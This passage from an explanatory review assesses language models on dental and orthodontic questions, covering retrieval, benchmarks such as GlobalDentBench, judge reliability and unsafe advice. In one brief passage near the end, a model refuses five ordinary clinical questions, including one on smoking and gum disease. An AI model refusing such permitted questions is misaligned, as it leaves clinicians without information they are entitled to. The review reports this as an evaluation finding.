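Suppose a systematic review on wisdom teeth ranks first in the search by meaning but 30th in the search by keyword. Its score is 1/61 + 1/90, or 0.0275. A small cohort study that ranks fifth in both searches scores 2/65, or 0.0308, so it ranks above the review. The formula doesn't account for study design. In the system that Vollmer and colleagues built, another model then reordered the top 20 passages, again by relevance to the question. Ranking by relevance alone does no harm when all the passages come from one guideline, but in a mixed collection it can place a weak study above a systematic review. Developers can counter this by labelling trusted sources and ranking them higher.

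The model then receives only extracts from documents. Vollmer and colleagues gave the model five passages of about 400 tokens each from a 156-page guideline. Five passages on wisdom teeth might all come from the same paper, with no indication that other studies disagree. If a paper is behind a paywall, the software may get only the abstract, which would give the authors' conclusion but perhaps not their reasons for distrusting the underlying studies.

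The model can go beyond the extracts when it writes the answer, even if its instructions forbid this. For example, it could turn Amberg and colleagues' finding of no statistically significant difference into the much stronger claim that "research has proved that wisdom teeth do not affect crowding".

Finally, the system attaches the sources. If the software copies the file name and page number from its own records, the document must exist, which prevents the invented references that models write from memory. However, the page may still not support the sentence that cites it. Similarly, many of the real papers that Elicit and SciSpace cited were irrelevant.

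### Asking ChatGPT-4 for evidence in 2023

*ChatGPT-4 as an Assistant for Evidence-Based Decision-Making Among General Dentists* (Shankar and Mohan, 2025) tested whether a dentist could get evidence from a chatbot simply by asking for it. The study was published in February 2025 but ran from May to December 2023.

Two dentists separately gave ChatGPT-4 five scenarios, each a choice between two options:

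- fluoride varnish or fluoride gel to prevent decay in children
- root-canal treatment in one visit or several
- sealants or fluoride varnish for children's permanent teeth
- a powered or a manual toothbrush for adults
- repair or replacement of a defective composite filling

They used the same nine prompts for each scenario. They introduced themselves and the question, then asked for systematic reviews, randomised trials and guidelines, with web links for each. Finally, they asked for a specific decision.

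ChatGPT-4 scored 13 out of 28 on every scenario, although the abstract gives 12. It earned ten points for listing the steps of evidence-based decision-making and breaking the question into patient, treatment, comparison and outcome. It earned two more for recognising the user as a professional and encouraging independent checks, and one for giving a specific decision. It got none of the 15 points for citing or linking to reviews, trials and guidelines.

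No point depended on whether the decision was correct, so ChatGPT-4 could have recommended the worse option in all five scenarios and still scored 13. The published criteria also give points for a reference's title, authors, journal and date without requiring that the work exist, so an invented reference might have raised the score.

Shankar and Mohan nevertheless conclude that ChatGPT-4 can save time compared with search engines, but they report no timings and no comparison with a search engine. They acknowledge that nobody has validated their scoring system. The study shows that one chatbot in 2023 did not supply the requested sources in five scenarios. It cannot show whether the chatbot's advice was good, or how a chatbot with working retrieval would have performed.

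### DentalBench: further training and retrieval

Developers can also train a model further on dental material. *DentalBench* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, August 2025) compared such training with retrieval. Its 36,597 questions, in English and Chinese, cover 16 dental fields, including orthodontics. Some are multiple-choice, while others ask for a definition or an open answer. The open questions include 181 from real exchanges between orthodontists and patients.

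The text collection contains about 337 million tokens, roughly 95% of them in English. It draws on 40 Chinese textbooks and related materials, 54,651 PubMed articles with free full text, and dental passages from larger medical collections. Because the PubMed articles had to be free, the collection leaves out much of the paywalled literature.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with about three billion adjustable numbers. To train it further, they went through four-fifths of the questions and their answers four times. For retrieval, they gave it the five passages closest in meaning to each question. They tested every version on the remaining fifth.

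| Questions | Original model | Further training | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, English (% correct) | 41.8 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| Multiple choice, Chinese (% correct) | 48.6 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 60.1 |
| Several correct options, Chinese (% correct) | 19.2 | 25.6 | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| Open, English (similarity score) | 34.5 | 37.7 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Open, Chinese (similarity score) | 20.9 | 22.4 | 30.2 | 30.1 |
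| Definitions, English (similarity score) | 29.6 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 29.7 |
| Definitions, Chinese (similarity score) | 11.2 | 15.3 | 22.1 | 20.9 |

On multiple-choice questions with one correct option, training and retrieval each raised the small model's score by six or seven percentage points, and together they raised it by 10 or 11. With both, it scored about as well as the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, which is more than twice its size and scored 60.3% in Chinese and 49.2% in English. GPT-4o, without either method, still scored much higher in English, at 74.0%.

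The model was trained on questions from the same sources as the test, not on the text collection, so part of the gain from training may come from learning the style of the questions rather than dentistry.

The scores for open answers are a poor measure of accuracy. They come from BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer in meaning. "Removing wisdom teeth prevents crowding" and "Removing wisdom teeth does not prevent crowding" share most of their words, so a wrong answer can score well. On English open questions, the original small model scored higher than GPT-4o (34.5 against 31.3), although GPT-4o was far better at multiple choice. Some of the Chinese questions and part of the collection came from textbooks, so retrieval's nine-point gain on Chinese open questions may partly reflect borrowed textbook wording.

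Specialised training does not guarantee a better dental model either. UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3 trained on medical material, correctly answered 46.1% of the English multiple-choice questions, compared with 55.6% for the general Llama 3.1 of the same size. The two models are based on different versions of Llama, so the medical training may not explain the whole gap.

Helali and colleagues found that developers have adapted general language models to dentistry instead of training models from scratch, because large enough collections of dental text do not exist. Retrieval is also easier to keep current, because when a guideline changes, the developer can replace the document without retraining the model.

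### Larger models with and without a guideline

Vollmer and colleagues published the most informative same-model test in August 2026. They wrote 50 questions about the German mouth cancer guideline and put them to five models, with and without passages from it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers against reference answers from the guideline, without information on which ones had used retrieval. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged answers with false or invented claims.

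| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | False claims without | False claims with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |

With the guideline, accuracy rose by 0.64 points on average. The gain was significant for the three weaker models but not for GPT-5 or DeepSeek, which had less room to improve. All five models then scored almost the same. The share of answers with false claims fell sharply for every model, from 42% to 4% on average.

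These conditions were close to ideal for retrieval. The system had only one document to search, and the reference answers came from it. Seventeen of the 50 questions were about the strength of a recommendation or its evidence, details that a model is unlikely to reproduce from its training. To answer a dentist's question about wisdom teeth, the system would also need to find the right documents among many.

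The grading is less certain than the table suggests. Three surgeons also scored the answers, but 98.5% of the time they could tell which ones had used the guideline, even after the researchers removed the citations. Their scores agreed closely with Claude's, but Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may share the surgeons' bias. The rates of false claims also depend heavily on the grader. In an earlier round, the surgeons flagged 1.3% of the answers Mistral gave without the guideline, while Claude flagged 36%. The large drop in false claims within every model is therefore more convincing than any single rate.

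When the researchers gave DeepSeek exactly the right section of the guideline, it scored 4.96 and made no false claims, compared with a score of 4.44 when the system had to search for the passages. The search usually ranked the needed section among the top five results, so the less relevant passages retrieved with it may have made DeepSeek's answers worse.

The study also shows why product comparisons mislead. In the earlier round, a customised ChatGPT running on GPT-5 with the guideline outscored five other systems by an average of 0.97 points. Adding the guideline to GPT-5 raised accuracy by only 0.30 points. The graders differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the product's lead may have come from its stronger model.

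#### When documents helped and when they did not

Steybe, Poxleitner and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a context-aware chatbot using retrieval-augmented generation for answering clinical questions*, found a smaller benefit with GPT-4. They asked 30 open questions about a condition in which part of the jawbone dies in patients taking certain drugs, such as bisphosphonates for bone loss. One version of GPT-4 received passages from 449 papers and the other did not. Ten experts rated their agreement with each answer from 1 to 5. With the passages, 69% of the ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 59% without them.

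Newer evidence cannot explain this gain, because the papers came from the reference lists of guidelines published up to 2021, the year of GPT-4's training cutoff. Giving GPT-4 the relevant text apparently helped even when it could have learned from that text in training. Without the papers, it wrongly suggested bisphosphonates as a treatment for a condition they can cause.

The version with retrieval also got a question wrong that GPT-4 alone answered correctly. When asked which additional drugs raise the risk in patients already taking drugs against bone loss, it named bisphosphonates, which belong to that same group, and then strayed from the question. Steybe and colleagues suspect that the papers contained too little on the subject.

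*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025) found no significant benefit from giving chatbots the American Heart Association's guideline. The test used 28 true/false statements about antibiotics that protect high-risk patients from a heart infection after dental procedures. GPT-4o was right 78.6% of the time with and without the guideline, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with it. The results without the guideline came from the researchers' earlier study, so updates to the models could have affected the comparison.

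The paper suggests that large models had already learned this well-known guideline, and that the search handled its tables of drugs and indications poorly. The scoring may also have penalised caution, because uncertain answers and refusals counted as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 42% with retrieval, below the 50% expected from guessing, and may often have declined to answer because the retrieved passages did not settle the question.

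In a pilot, ten dental students answered the statements alone and, at least a month later, with DeepSeek. The five postgraduates improved from 85.0% to 86.4%, while the five undergraduates fell from 82.9% to 79.3%. Neither change was significant, but both groups took about 70% longer with DeepSeek. The pilot had no group that only read the guideline, which would have been the most useful comparison for a dentist choosing between the chatbot and the guideline.

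Retrieval can also make a treatment plan worse. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o plan treatment for 40 implant cases with and without consensus reports and treatment guides. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.642). With the documents, GPT-4o cited its sources more precisely (p = 0.046), but without them it planned implant positions better (p = 0.025). Experts judged five aspects of each plan, and neither difference would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.01. For some complications that affected only the gums, the documents led GPT-4o to recommend unnecessary bone grafts.

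Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios*, gave six models access to 60 dental guidelines. The six included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are among the newest models in these tests. Retrieval reduced false claims on direct questions, but those questions came from the same guideline passages that the system searched, which again favoured retrieval. In simulated conversations with patients, the effect of retrieval was mixed and sometimes harmful.

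### Who publishes the pages a chatbot finds

A system that searches the open web also finds pages from businesses with something to sell. In November 2026, Simon Fraser University in Canada announced a study of this problem outside dentistry (SFU News, *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice*, 2026). Running searches from five cities, the researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells can help with Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy.

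The 540 queries produced 5,025 links. Of these, 49.1% led to research institutions, 3.7% to public institutions and 23.4% to businesses that sell treatments. The share leading to such businesses was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. According to the researchers, many of the stem cell businesses made unsupported claims.

About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics that offer a behavioural therapy for autism, not stem cells. The researchers had not asked about this therapy. They believe the clinics published pages about stem cells to appear in more searches. If so, businesses can influence a chatbot's sources in much the same way as they influence search results.

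The percentages count links and don't measure how often answers are wrong, since a chatbot may cite a clinic for a harmless fact. They also may not apply to orthodontics, where the evidence and market are different. But orthodontic practices and aligner companies also publish advice about treatments they sell. A dentist or patient who gets an answer about wisdom teeth should therefore check whether the source is a review, a professional body or a clinic that performs extractions.

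Gavrilova and Galli recommend retrieval from a curated collection instead of an ordinary web search. This can keep advertising out, but someone has to choose the documents and keep them current. The collection in *OralAgent* (2026), for example, consists of 331 Chinese and 37 English dental textbooks. Its developers kept only numbered pages and used a language model to remove paragraphs without suitable dental content. This filtering does not test whether a recommendation is still valid. A collection last updated in 2025 could include the wisdom-tooth reviews by Lyros and colleagues and by Palikaraki and colleagues, but not the 2026 review by Amberg and colleagues.

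## From short questions to patient cases

Dentists can look up which treatments usually work, but they still have to decide which one suits each patient. Most tests of chatbots in dentistry leave out that decision because their questions have the same answer for every patient. When researchers ask about a particular patient, chatbots usually score lower, though the size of the drop depends heavily on how the researchers build and grade the test.

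### What examination scores measure

*Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* (Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues, 2026) combined 39 studies and found an average accuracy of 63.7% (95% confidence interval 60.3% to 67.1%). The meta-analysis appeared in May 2026, but its search ended in January 2025, so it mostly describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The confidence interval covers only the average. The prediction interval, which estimates where a new study's result would fall, runs from 29.7% to 91.7%, so the average is little help in predicting how a particular chatbot would do on a particular test.

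Despite the review's title, only 17 of its studies used multiple-choice or true/false questions alone. Another 17 used open questions, including the 2023 dental and 2024 orthodontic comparisons. The reviewers treated average marks in these two comparisons as percentages of correct answers. They converted ChatGPT-4's 7.2 out of 10 to 72%, although a chatbot can average 7.2 by giving 20 fairly good answers, without getting 72% of the questions right.

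Some of the included studies separated knowledge questions from case questions within one examination. On the Polish final dentistry examination, GPT-4o answered 72.9% of 188 knowledge questions correctly but only four of 11 case questions. On American examination questions, ChatGPT-4 scored 88% on knowledge and 71% on case histories.

Newer models also score lower on cases than on knowledge questions, but the size of the drop varies widely. *Performance comparison of large language models on pediatric dentistry questions* (Başkan and Başkan, 2025) tested models on 96 knowledge questions and 31 case questions from the Turkish entrance examination for dental specialists. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.8% on knowledge and 90.3% on cases, while GPT-5 fell from 91.6% to 61.3%. Perplexity fell from 84.4% to 16.1%, or five correct answers out of 31. Random guessing among the five options would get about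 six right. Both sets of questions were multiple choice, so a difference in format cannot explain these drops.

Writing a treatment plan is even harder because there are no options to choose from. The chatbot has to pick out the important findings, decide on a treatment and put the steps in order. If a plan needed five independent decisions and the chatbot got each right 80% of the time, all five would be right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

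### GlobalDentBench's questions and scores

*GlobalDentBench* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, May 2026), the largest test of this difference, put 8,978 questions to 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1. The source material came from 88 countries and regions.

| Format | Questions | Source | Scoring | Mean of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 3,679 | Licensing examinations | Match with the answer key | 81.34% |
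| Short answer | 3,709 | Dental textbooks | Right or wrong, decided by a judge model | 64.53% |
| Case | 1,590 | Case reports from 2020 to 2025 | Share of five key points covered, decided by a judge model | 22.34% |

The last score means that answers covered, on average, about 1.1 of the five key points, not that the models solved 22% of the cases. The formats also differ in source and difficulty, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so the fall from 81% to 22% does not measure the effect of format alone.

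They also sorted the questions by the kind of reasoning required and averaged the scores across formats. The models scored 74.01% on recalling facts, 55.64% on routine reasoning about typical cases, and 35.71% on questions that depended on a patient's individual circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on this last group, with 46.75%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 63.27%.

More expensive models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.59% at $3.72 per 1,000 questions, while Grok 4 scored 57.77% at $38.14.

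An automated system extracted the questions from the source documents. Six senior dentists then checked all the multiple-choice and short-answer questions, but only 523 of the 1,590 case questions. They accepted 96.78% of these 523. If the unchecked case questions were equally good, about 34 of them would be faulty, which is too few to explain the low score on the case questions.

### How key points become a case score

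For each case, the system took five key points from the published report. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each answer, giving 20 points for every key point covered and no partial credit.

The article's example is a 66-year-old man with three years of recurring abscesses and dull pain around his upper left first molar. The pulp was dead, the tooth was loose, and a gum pocket on one side was 14 mm deep. X-rays showed bone loss beside the root and at its tip. His bite put harmful pressure on the tooth, and he wore a poorly designed partial denture. The task was to give a diagnosis and a sequence of treatments.

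Gemini 3 Flash, here also a contestant, diagnosed a combined infection of the root canal and the surrounding gum and bone. The judge scored its plan as follows:

| Key point from the case report | Gemini's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The dead pulp and the bone loss at the root tip show that the root canal is involved | Made the same connection | 20 |
| The 14 mm defect needs a bone graft and a membrane | Recommended both | 20 |
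| The tooth's response to root-canal treatment ruled out a vertical root fracture | Suggested checking for a fracture during later surgery | 0 |
| Root-canal treatment comes first, followed by two months of observation | Recommended two to three months of observation | 20 |
| The dentist must correct the bite and replace the denture | Recommended both | 20 |
| **Total** | | **80** |

The missed point depends on how the tooth responded to treatment, which neither a model nor a dentist could have known from the question. Gemini's plan reasonably allowed for this uncertainty by including a waiting period, with surgery only if a deep pocket remained. The lost 20 points are therefore weak evidence about its clinical reasoning. The first key point, by contrast, was easy to earn because the question already contained the findings.

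One example cannot show how many of the other key points depend on such details. But this answer scored 80 against an average of 22, so a typical case may well contain more points that a reader could not infer from the question.

### Orthodontic scores and unsafe answers

Orthodontics had the lowest mean score of the 14 dental disciplines, at 50.59%, compared with 63.66% for diseases of the lining of the mouth. These averages weight the three formats equally, so they do not measure performance on cases alone. Scores in orthodontics ranged from 42.22% for Qwen3.5-Flash to 56.96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six of the 12 models had their lowest score in orthodontics.

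The judge also rated each of the 19,080 case answers for possible harm. It marked an answer unsafe if following it could cause reversible harm, such as an avoidable complication or treatment that has to be redone, or irreversible harm, such as avoidable tooth loss or a delayed cancer diagnosis.

| Rating | All case answers | Orthodontic case answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of reversible harm | 26.50% | 42.11% |
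| Risk of irreversible or life-threatening harm | 4.51% | 2.19% |
| All unsafe answers | 31.01% | 44.30% |

Orthodontics had the highest unsafe rate of any discipline, but its rate of irreversible risks was less than half the overall rate. Severe risks were most common in questions about drugs and general health, at 14.15%. Orthodontic steps planned in the wrong order may add months to a patient's treatment, while a wrong drug decision can do permanent damage.

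The article's text does not give the number of orthodontic cases, but the published rates are consistent with 19. With 12 models, 19 cases would produce 228 answers. If 96 of these carried a reversible risk and five an irreversible one, the rates would be 42.11% and 2.19%, or 44.30% combined. No smaller number of cases fits all three rates, but a multiple of 19, such as 38, would also fit.

If there were only 19 cases, the orthodontic rate is quite uncertain. The margin of error would be about six percentage points if each model failed on different cases, and about 24 points if all the models failed on the same ones. Gum disease and related implant problems had the second-highest unsafe rate, at 38.78%, so replacing a few cases could have changed the ranking. All five answers with an irreversible risk could have come from one case.

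Across all disciplines, the share of unsafe answers varied widely by model, from 15.97% to 45.85%. GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models had the lowest rates, and Grok 4, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-Flash had the highest. Every model gave some answers that the judge considered capable of causing irreversible harm.

### Why orthodontics is hard to put into words

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models do better where dentists use standard terms for recognisable patterns of disease. A written description of an ulcer can contain most of what a dentist needs to narrow down the diagnosis. Orthodontic planning depends more on the three-dimensional positions of teeth and jaws, the patient's growth stage, and changes over years of treatment. It also depends on whether the patient will cooperate.

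Orthodontists get much of this information from X-rays. *Classification Performance of General-Purpose Multimodal Large Language Models Across Orthodontic Radiographic Tasks* describes three common kinds. A side-view X-ray of the skull shows how the jaws relate to each other, an X-ray of the hand and wrist shows how far growth has progressed, and a panoramic image shows which teeth are developing or coming through. A phrase such as "moderate crowding in a growing patient" leaves out most of these details.

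This explanation is plausible but untested. Children's dentistry and prosthodontics, which also depend on growth, behaviour or the design of appliances, had the next-lowest scores. But the orthodontic questions may have been harder than the others. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving a model the same orthodontic cases with and without the images, or by comparing it with orthodontists who see only the text.

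### How reliable the automatic judge is

Gemini 3 Flash graded its own answers as well as the other models' and came second overall, behind another Gemini model. Language models sometimes favour their own text, which could have affected the ranking. Such a bias is unlikely to explain the low average for cases, because ten of the 12 models came from other companies. Gemini models were also not always ranked first, as Claude came first on the questions about individual circumstances.

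Two dentists reviewed 300 of the judge's short-answer decisions and 1,500 of its key-point decisions, and agreed with 98.15% of them. On a small set that both reviewed, the dentists agreed with each other 96.67% of the time. The judge's agreement rate is high even considering that the models missed about 78% of all key points, which means a judge that marked every point "not covered" would have agreed with the dentists roughly 78% of the time.

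The 98.15% applies only to whether short answers were right and whether key points appeared in case answers. The dentists did not review the harm ratings, so the unsafe rates of 31.01% and 44.30% have much weaker support than the scores. Rating harm also requires more judgment, because it involves predicting what would happen if a dentist followed the plan.

Judge models can disagree a good deal when they assess a whole answer. Teixeira Barbosa, Robles Cantero and Brizuela Velasco (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Language Models on Clinician-Reviewed Dental Questions*, asked eight models 30 open questions in June 2026. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement and contained none of the listed errors. Claude Opus 4.8 was the main judge, and two OpenAI models agreed with only 81.7% and 83.8% of its verdicts. GPT-5.5 graded its own answers more strictly than Claude did, marking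 76.7% of them correct compared with Claude's 93.3%.

Part of the difference from GlobalDentBench comes from what the judges had to decide. If two judges agreed on each of five points 98.15% of the time, and agreement on each point were independent of the others, they would agree on all five about 91% of the time. The remaining difference may arise because the requirements were less precise or because Teixeira Barbosa and colleagues compared models with each other instead of with dentists.

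### More than one acceptable plan

Each case report in GlobalDentBench describes what one team did for one patient. Journals tend to publish unusual or instructive cases, so the models might do better on a dentist's ordinary patients. The published plan may also be only one of several good ones, and an answer that proposed a different one would lose points.

Human examinations have the same problem. At the American Board of Orthodontics, trained examiners use rubrics to grade written answers to cases. The board acknowledges that other answers may be acceptable but gives no credit for answers outside the rubric. This keeps the grading consistent, but sound decisions sometimes lose marks.

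Orthodontists often disagree about treatment. According to *Prediction of Orthodontic Extraction Decisions Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, even experienced orthodontists are unsure in about 20% to 25% of patients whether to remove permanent teeth to make room. If the reference plan includes extractions, a model that proposed another way to gain space would lose marks, even if many orthodontists would have chosen that alternative.

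*Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* measured how often orthodontists disagree. Three orthodontists read 40 fictional cases and, for each, chose among clear aligners, fixed braces, either of the two, an examination before any decision, and referral for advanced or surgical assessment. All three agreed on only 17 cases, and two of the three agreed on the other 23.

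On 20 May 2026, the researchers presented each case to four chatbots in Turkish, worded as a patient might write it. The table compares the chatbots' advice with the orthodontists' choices. An answer counts as unsafe if two other orthodontists, after resolving any disagreements, considered it potentially misleading or clinically inappropriate.

| Chatbot | Matched the majority | Matched the dissenter where there was one | Matched individual orthodontists' choices | Unsafe answers |
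|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking) | 82.5% | 57.5% | 74.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 20.0% |
| Copilot | 42.5% | 52.5% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.5% | 42.5% | 39.2% | 62.5% |

The chatbots differed significantly when the researchers used the majority's choices as the reference, but not when they used the dissenter's choice instead in the 23 disputed cases (p = 0.238). The second comparison is deliberately harsh because it always treats the less common opinion as correct. The chatbots keep their original order in the fourth column, which counts all 120 individual choices equally.

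These figures also provide a human comparison, which GlobalDentBench lacks. On average, pairs of orthodontists chose the same option in 61.7% of cases. ChatGPT matched an individual orthodontist more often than that, and Claude about as often. ChatGPT's 82.5% agreement with the majority may therefore be close to what another orthodontist would achieve on the same written descriptions. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether a 22% case score is poor or normal for a dentist.

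Some of the chatbots' answers were poor even where most of the orthodontists agreed. In 19 cases, most of the orthodontists wanted an examination or a specialist assessment before choosing an appliance. Copilot recommended neither in 17 of these cases, Gemini in 16, Claude in six and ChatGPT in two. Gemini recommended clear aligners in 29 of the 40 cases, although most of the orthodontists preferred them in only seven. A patient who followed that advice might arrive at the practice already set on an appliance that cannot correct the problem.

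All four chatbots matched the majority in all five mild cases, so questions about a particular patient are not always difficult for a chatbot. The differences appeared mainly when the decision was complicated or important information was missing.

### When the chatbot has to ask questions

GlobalDentBench gives a model the case in a single message. In a dental practice, the patient may mention only the pain, and the dentist has to ask about medication, earlier treatment and everything else that matters.

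Ma and colleagues tested this difference in November and December 2025 with 118 published dental cases. A language model played the patient and answered questions from the tested model, which played the dentist and decided when it had enough information to write a plan. In a second run, the tested model received the full case at once. The table also includes their open questions about guidelines. All scores run from 0 to 1.

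| Model | Guideline questions | Full case supplied | Model questions the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGPT | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

Every model did much worse when it had to gather the information itself. Some stopped asking questions too early. In cases involving implants, for example, models often failed to find out how much bone the patient had, which can determine whether an implant is possible. The grading was strict about such gaps, and a single missing safety point could reduce the score for that part of the answer to zero.

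When given the full case, five of the six models scored about as well as they did on guideline questions, or better. By contrast, scores on GlobalDentBench fell from 65% on short answers to 22% on cases. The most likely reason for the difference is the grading. Ma and colleagues based their criteria on 37 general standards that a panel of experts had agreed on, such as checking for reasons not to extract a tooth. GlobalDentBench instead used key points taken from what each report described. The two tests also used different cases and models, but the comparison is still a good reason not to treat 22% as a measure of how well models can reason about patients.

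GPT-4.1 graded the answers and ranked the models much as human experts did. Some authors work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, the top-ranked model. This conflict of interest weakens confidence in the ranking more than in the drop between the last two columns, which affected every model.

The wording of a case can affect a chatbot's accuracy even when no information is missing. Helali and colleagues describe a study of oral diseases in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80.18% to 61.80% when the researchers replaced standardised descriptions with less regular ones. Dentists write their notes in different ways, so tests with carefully edited cases probably overestimate how well the same model would do with real records.

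### Tests of newer models in 2026

Several models that were released after the GlobalDentBench comparison, or left out of it, have done well on narrower tasks. In the June 2026 test by Teixeira Barbosa and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered 29 of the 30 questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 answered 28, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 27. The questions mainly covered gum disease, implants and medication. None covered orthodontics, and most concerned guidelines rather than complete patient cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on this test but 63% on GlobalDentBench, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

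The mistakes were still clinically important. Some models recommended clindamycin to prevent heart infections after dental treatment, although the American Heart Association had dropped it as an alternative in 2021. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer five questions, including one about smoking and gum disease, and answered 24 of the other 25 correctly.

*Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* (Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu, 2026) tested three chatbots on the records of 105 real patients with advanced gum disease. In July 2026, the researchers gave the chatbots prepared summaries and asked them to classify how severe the disease was, how fast it was progressing and how much of the mouth it affected. Each chatbot classified every case three times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the experts on all three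 classifications in 99.0% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 85.7%. The two main experts had initially agreed with each other in 88.6% of cases.

These results are better than any case score in GlobalDentBench, but the task was much easier. Clinicians had already taken the measurements from the charts and X-rays, and the instructions specified which published rules to apply. Even so, Claude and Gemini underestimated the severity of some borderline cases. They gave too much weight to modest bone loss on the X-ray when another measurement was enough to put the patient in the more severe stage.

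Reading the chart is another source of error. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Dental Chart Image Interpretation*, published in September 2026, GPT-5 Thinking did about as well as dental students on most types of question but worse than first-year residents on several. When a chart did not contain the requested information, the students and residents never invented an answer, but GPT-5 Pro did so 2.2% of the time and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini did so 46.7% of the time.

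None of these case studies tested GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so their results describe models available up to July 2026 and may underestimate what the best models could do in December.
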